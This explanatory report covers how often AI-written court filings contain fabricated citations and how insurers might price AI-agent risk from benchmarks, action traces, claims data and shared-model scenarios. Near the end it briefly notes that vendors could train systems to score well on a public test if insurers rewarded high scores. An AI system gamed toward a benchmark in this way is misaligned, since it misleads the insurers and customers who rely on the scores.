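Most of the gap between one in 15 and one in 42,000 comes from comparing citations with whole cases and from including cases without any AI-written argument, not from people catching errors. The rest could be due to filers checking their citations, fabrications going unnoticed, or models having improved since the tests.

Lawyers' checking probably explains a good part of it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, as did 96% of summer associates in one survey. Lawyers also filed almost five times as many federal civil cases as self-represented plaintiffs after ChatGPT's release, according to Cohen-Sasson's figures. Yet Hicks reports that most decisions in the database involve people without lawyers. The filing figures leave out state courts,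 where many people have no lawyer, and lawyers may also avoid errors by using better research tools. Even so, looking up the cases very likely makes some difference.

A Stanford CIS sample of 114 lawyers' cases supports the same conclusion, since they overwhelmingly involved solo practitioners or small firms. These lawyers may have no colleague or librarian to check a draft. There are also many of them, so we can't tell how much higher their rate of such cases is without knowing how many filings they make with AI.

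Missed errors must also explain some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the fabricated references in scientific papers. Courts probably catch more when an opposing lawyer reads the filing. However, Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of the cases with AI-flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and that the flagged cases ended early more often. Judges have little reason to check the citations in a case they are dismissing for lack of jurisdiction.

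The evidence on newer models conflicts. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain why his count has fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not improve steadily from version to version and that the number of filings with fabricated citations was growing. Their tests stop at GPT-5.1, so they can't rule out a large improvement in the models people used in 2026.

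The drop from 462 to 376 is too large to be chance, but late additions will probably shrink it. The database grew by 150 cases between Vaquill's count in October and Robert's in November. Robert counts only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the new entries must concern earlier decisions. But if AI use kept rising through 2026, recorded cases per AI-written filing fell faster than the count.

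Better models therefore plausibly explain part of the recent decline, along with more careful filers and judges who no longer find fake citations worth writing about. But better models can't explain most of the gap in earlier years, when people were filing documents written by the same models that Liu and colleagues tested.

A random audit of court filings could settle much of this. Researchers would draw several thousand filings, including some by lawyers and some from before 2022, and look up every citation. The older filings would provide a baseline for human error. Liu and colleagues found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models existed.

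Software could do some of the searching. The best system Liu and colleagues tested, an agent using GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted in excerpts from legal briefs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. This implies that only about four in ten warnings were correct, so people would still need to check them.

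### Insurers use tests where they have no claims

An insurer that sells cover for AI agents today can't wait until it has enough claims to base its prices on. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use scores from performance tests as "quasi-actuarial" data, then adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards. They compare this with cyber insurance, where an insurer may have experts attack a customer's network to test its security. They also suggest that insurers work with model developers to track how much each customer uses AI.

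Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, is more guarded about test results. He says insurers can use developers' evaluations to decide which kinds of failure to consider, but not as loss experience. He expects insurers to price scenarios, as cyber insurers did before they had a long claims history. For instance, an insurer might guess that a customer's agent will send a $200,000 payment to the wrong firm once in 50 years and destroy $1 million of data once in 200 years. The expected cost is $4,000 plus $5,000, or $9,000 a year, but both amounts and both frequencies are judgments.

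Zhu also argues that the authority a company gives its AI should strongly affect the price. The same model may pose little risk when it drafts letters for staff to check and much more when it can move money. A test of the model alone can't measure that difference.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to price the risk of an agent's actions, using a *trace*, the log of what the agent did during one task. Software sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores each action on five points: whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain the outcome is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the rest, so an action that scores zero on it, such as reading data, adds nothing to the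 total.

The method turns the scores into a probability of a claim and combines it with the customer's circumstances and the policy's terms:

*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *L* is the expected cost of claims for the task, *p* the probability of a claim and *v* a discount for losses that are hard to attribute. The customer bears a share *ρ*, *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit. "E" means the average over possible losses. If *p* is 0.2%, *v* is 0.8, *ρ* is 10% and the loss would be $60,000 with a $10,000 deductible, the insurer should expect to pay $72 per task:

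0.002 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $72

The insurer can use the same estimate to prevent losses. If an agent is about to delete a database, the deletion has a 1% chance of leading to a $50,000 claim, and human review would catch 80% of such mistakes, then review saves $400 on average and is worth doing if it costs less than that.

| Input or result | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|
| Agents' actions | Measured, in logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks |
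| Link between the scores and failed tasks | Measured on 5,000 of those logs, but fairly weak |
| Customers, the value of their assets and the size of losses | Assumed, through customer profiles and loss scenarios |
| Whether a failed task leads to a claim | Assumed, because closed claims for AI agents do not yet exist |
| Price accuracy | Calculated on 25,000 simulated tasks |

The scores are only weakly linked to failure. For a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful task, they rank the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

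In the headline result, pricing each task by its trace and customer cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, compared with charging every customer of a product the same. But the simulated losses come from rules that use much the same information as the prices, so much of this improvement follows from the design of the simulation. Experts who audited 300 loss estimates accepted 295 unchanged, which shows that specialists find the rules sensible but does not show that real losses follow them.

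Xu and colleagues also report that selective human review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% across 1,000 logs of real actions, though the dollar amounts are still assumptions. They acknowledge the lack of claims data and designed the method so that insurers can replace the assumed losses with real ones.

### How to combine tests and claims

An insurer with a few claims can combine them with its test results, using a method actuaries call credibility weighting. It treats the test-based estimate as if it were a certain amount of past experience, then adds the real experience to it.

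Suppose each customer's AI handles 10,000 tasks a year and fails 2% of them on a realistic benchmark. If one failure in 10,000 leads to a claim, the insurer should expect 0.02 claims per policy-year. It decides to give this estimate the same weight as 100 policy-years of experience, which amounts to two imaginary claims. It then observes one real claim in 400 policy-years:

combined rate = (0.02 × 100 + 1) / (100 + 400) = 3/500 = 0.006

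The combined rate is 0.6% a year, between the 2% from the benchmark and the 0.25% from claims alone. The usual statistical model for this calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.12% to 1.4%, so the insurer still knows the rate only roughly.

The benchmark measures only the 2% failure rate on test tasks. The share of failures that lead to claims is a guess, and any error in it puts the initial estimate off by the same factor. The next table shows how the answer changes if the initial estimate is three times too low or too high, and how much the answer depends on the weight given to that estimate.

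| Estimate before any claims | Combined rate, worth 20 policy-years | Combined rate, worth 100 policy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67% a year | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 2% a year | 0.33% | 0.60% |
| 6% a year | 0.52% | 1.40% |

The highest answer is more than four times the lowest when the benchmark estimate has a weight of 100, but less than twice the lowest when the weight is 20. An insurer that has never checked how many failures become claims should therefore give its benchmark estimate a low weight, even if the estimate is based on many test questions.

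The claims also need correcting. If handlers have so far received and recognised only half of the AI claims, the 400 policy-years provide as much information as 200 with complete claims records, and the combined rate is 3/300, or 1%.

The insurer should also check whether the two sources agree. The benchmark estimate predicted eight claims in 400 policy-years, but there was only one. With a weight of 100, the estimate is uncertain enough that one claim or fewer had about a 10% chance. The gap isn't alarming, but it is a good reason to find out whether staff are correcting the AI's errors or claims handlers are failing to record them.

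### Old claims and shared models

The calculation assumes that last year's AI is like this year's, although claims data about a model can go out of date within months.

One remedy is to give older data less weight. Suppose the 400 policy-years came from four equal years, and the insurer halves the weight for each year that has passed. The 400 policy-years then count as 187.5. If the single claim happened in the latest year, the combined rate is 1.04%. If it happened in the oldest year, the rate is 0.74%. This weighting effectively discards more than half of the insurer's data, which is a waste if the AI hasn't really changed.

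Benchmarks are a better remedy when the old model is still available. The insurer can run the old and new versions on the same tasks, then multiply the old claim rate by the new version's failure rate divided by the old version's. If the new version fails half as often, the insurer would halve the old claim rate. It wouldn't need to know what share of failures become claims, as long as that share stays the same. The share may change if the remaining errors are harder to spot, so the insurer should also compare the kinds of error each version makes.

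The insurer has to run the test because it can't assume that a newer version is safer. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 fabricated citations at more than five times the rate of the best GPT-4o version.

Shared models are a harder problem, since three developers' models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies doesn't remove the risk of a shared fault. Let *q* be the probability of a fault that affects everyone in a given year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches:

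*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average loss in a year with the fault − average loss in an ordinary year)²

In an invented example, the chance *q* of a year with the fault is 2%, and losses average $1,000 per customer in an ordinary year and $50,000 in a year with the fault. The expected loss per customer is $1,980, and its standard deviation stays near $6,900 whether the insurer has 10,000 customers or a million.

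In an ordinary year, claims average $1,000 per customer, about half the true average. An insurer that combined those claims with a benchmark estimate in the usual way would become more confident in a price that was too low. Most benchmarks wouldn't correct this error, because they test the current model and don't estimate the chance that a future update will break it everywhere.

The insurer can use claims and tests to price ordinary errors, and separately use scenarios to decide how much it could pay if a widely used model failed. Xu and colleagues recommend limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public support for shared failures. Trout and colleagues would also have insurers exclude shared failures they can't currently insure, including losses from a failure at the model's developer. That would protect insurers but leave customers to bear losses they can do little to prevent.

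### Which evidence suits which decision

Researchers can run benchmarks before anyone gets hurt, repeat them after each update and count every error, which is the case for trusting them more than claims. But claims come from real customers, include the effect of human checking and put a monetary value on the loss. Claims are also harder for vendors to game. If insurers gave discounts for high scores on a public test, vendors would have a reason to train their systems for it.

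| Decision | Better evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two models | Tests on the company's own tasks | Both models face the same questions |
| Approving an update | The same tests, before and after | Claims would arrive too late |
| Pricing ordinary errors | Claims, once there are enough, with tests to adjust for new versions | Claims include cost and human checking |
| Deciding how much cover to sell to users of one model | Scenarios | Neither tests nor past claims show the chance of a shared fault |
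| Deciding whether staff can stop reviewing the AI's answers | An audit of answers before review | Claims describe the AI and its reviewers together |

A company could most easily misread its loss records when deciding whether to keep checking its AI's work. If a law firm's AI fabricates 2% of citations and staff catch 95% of those, only one citation in 1,000 reaches a court as a fabrication, and the firm may go years without a complaint. If a partner takes that record as proof that the AI is reliable and ends the checks, the firm will file 20 times as many fabricated citations.
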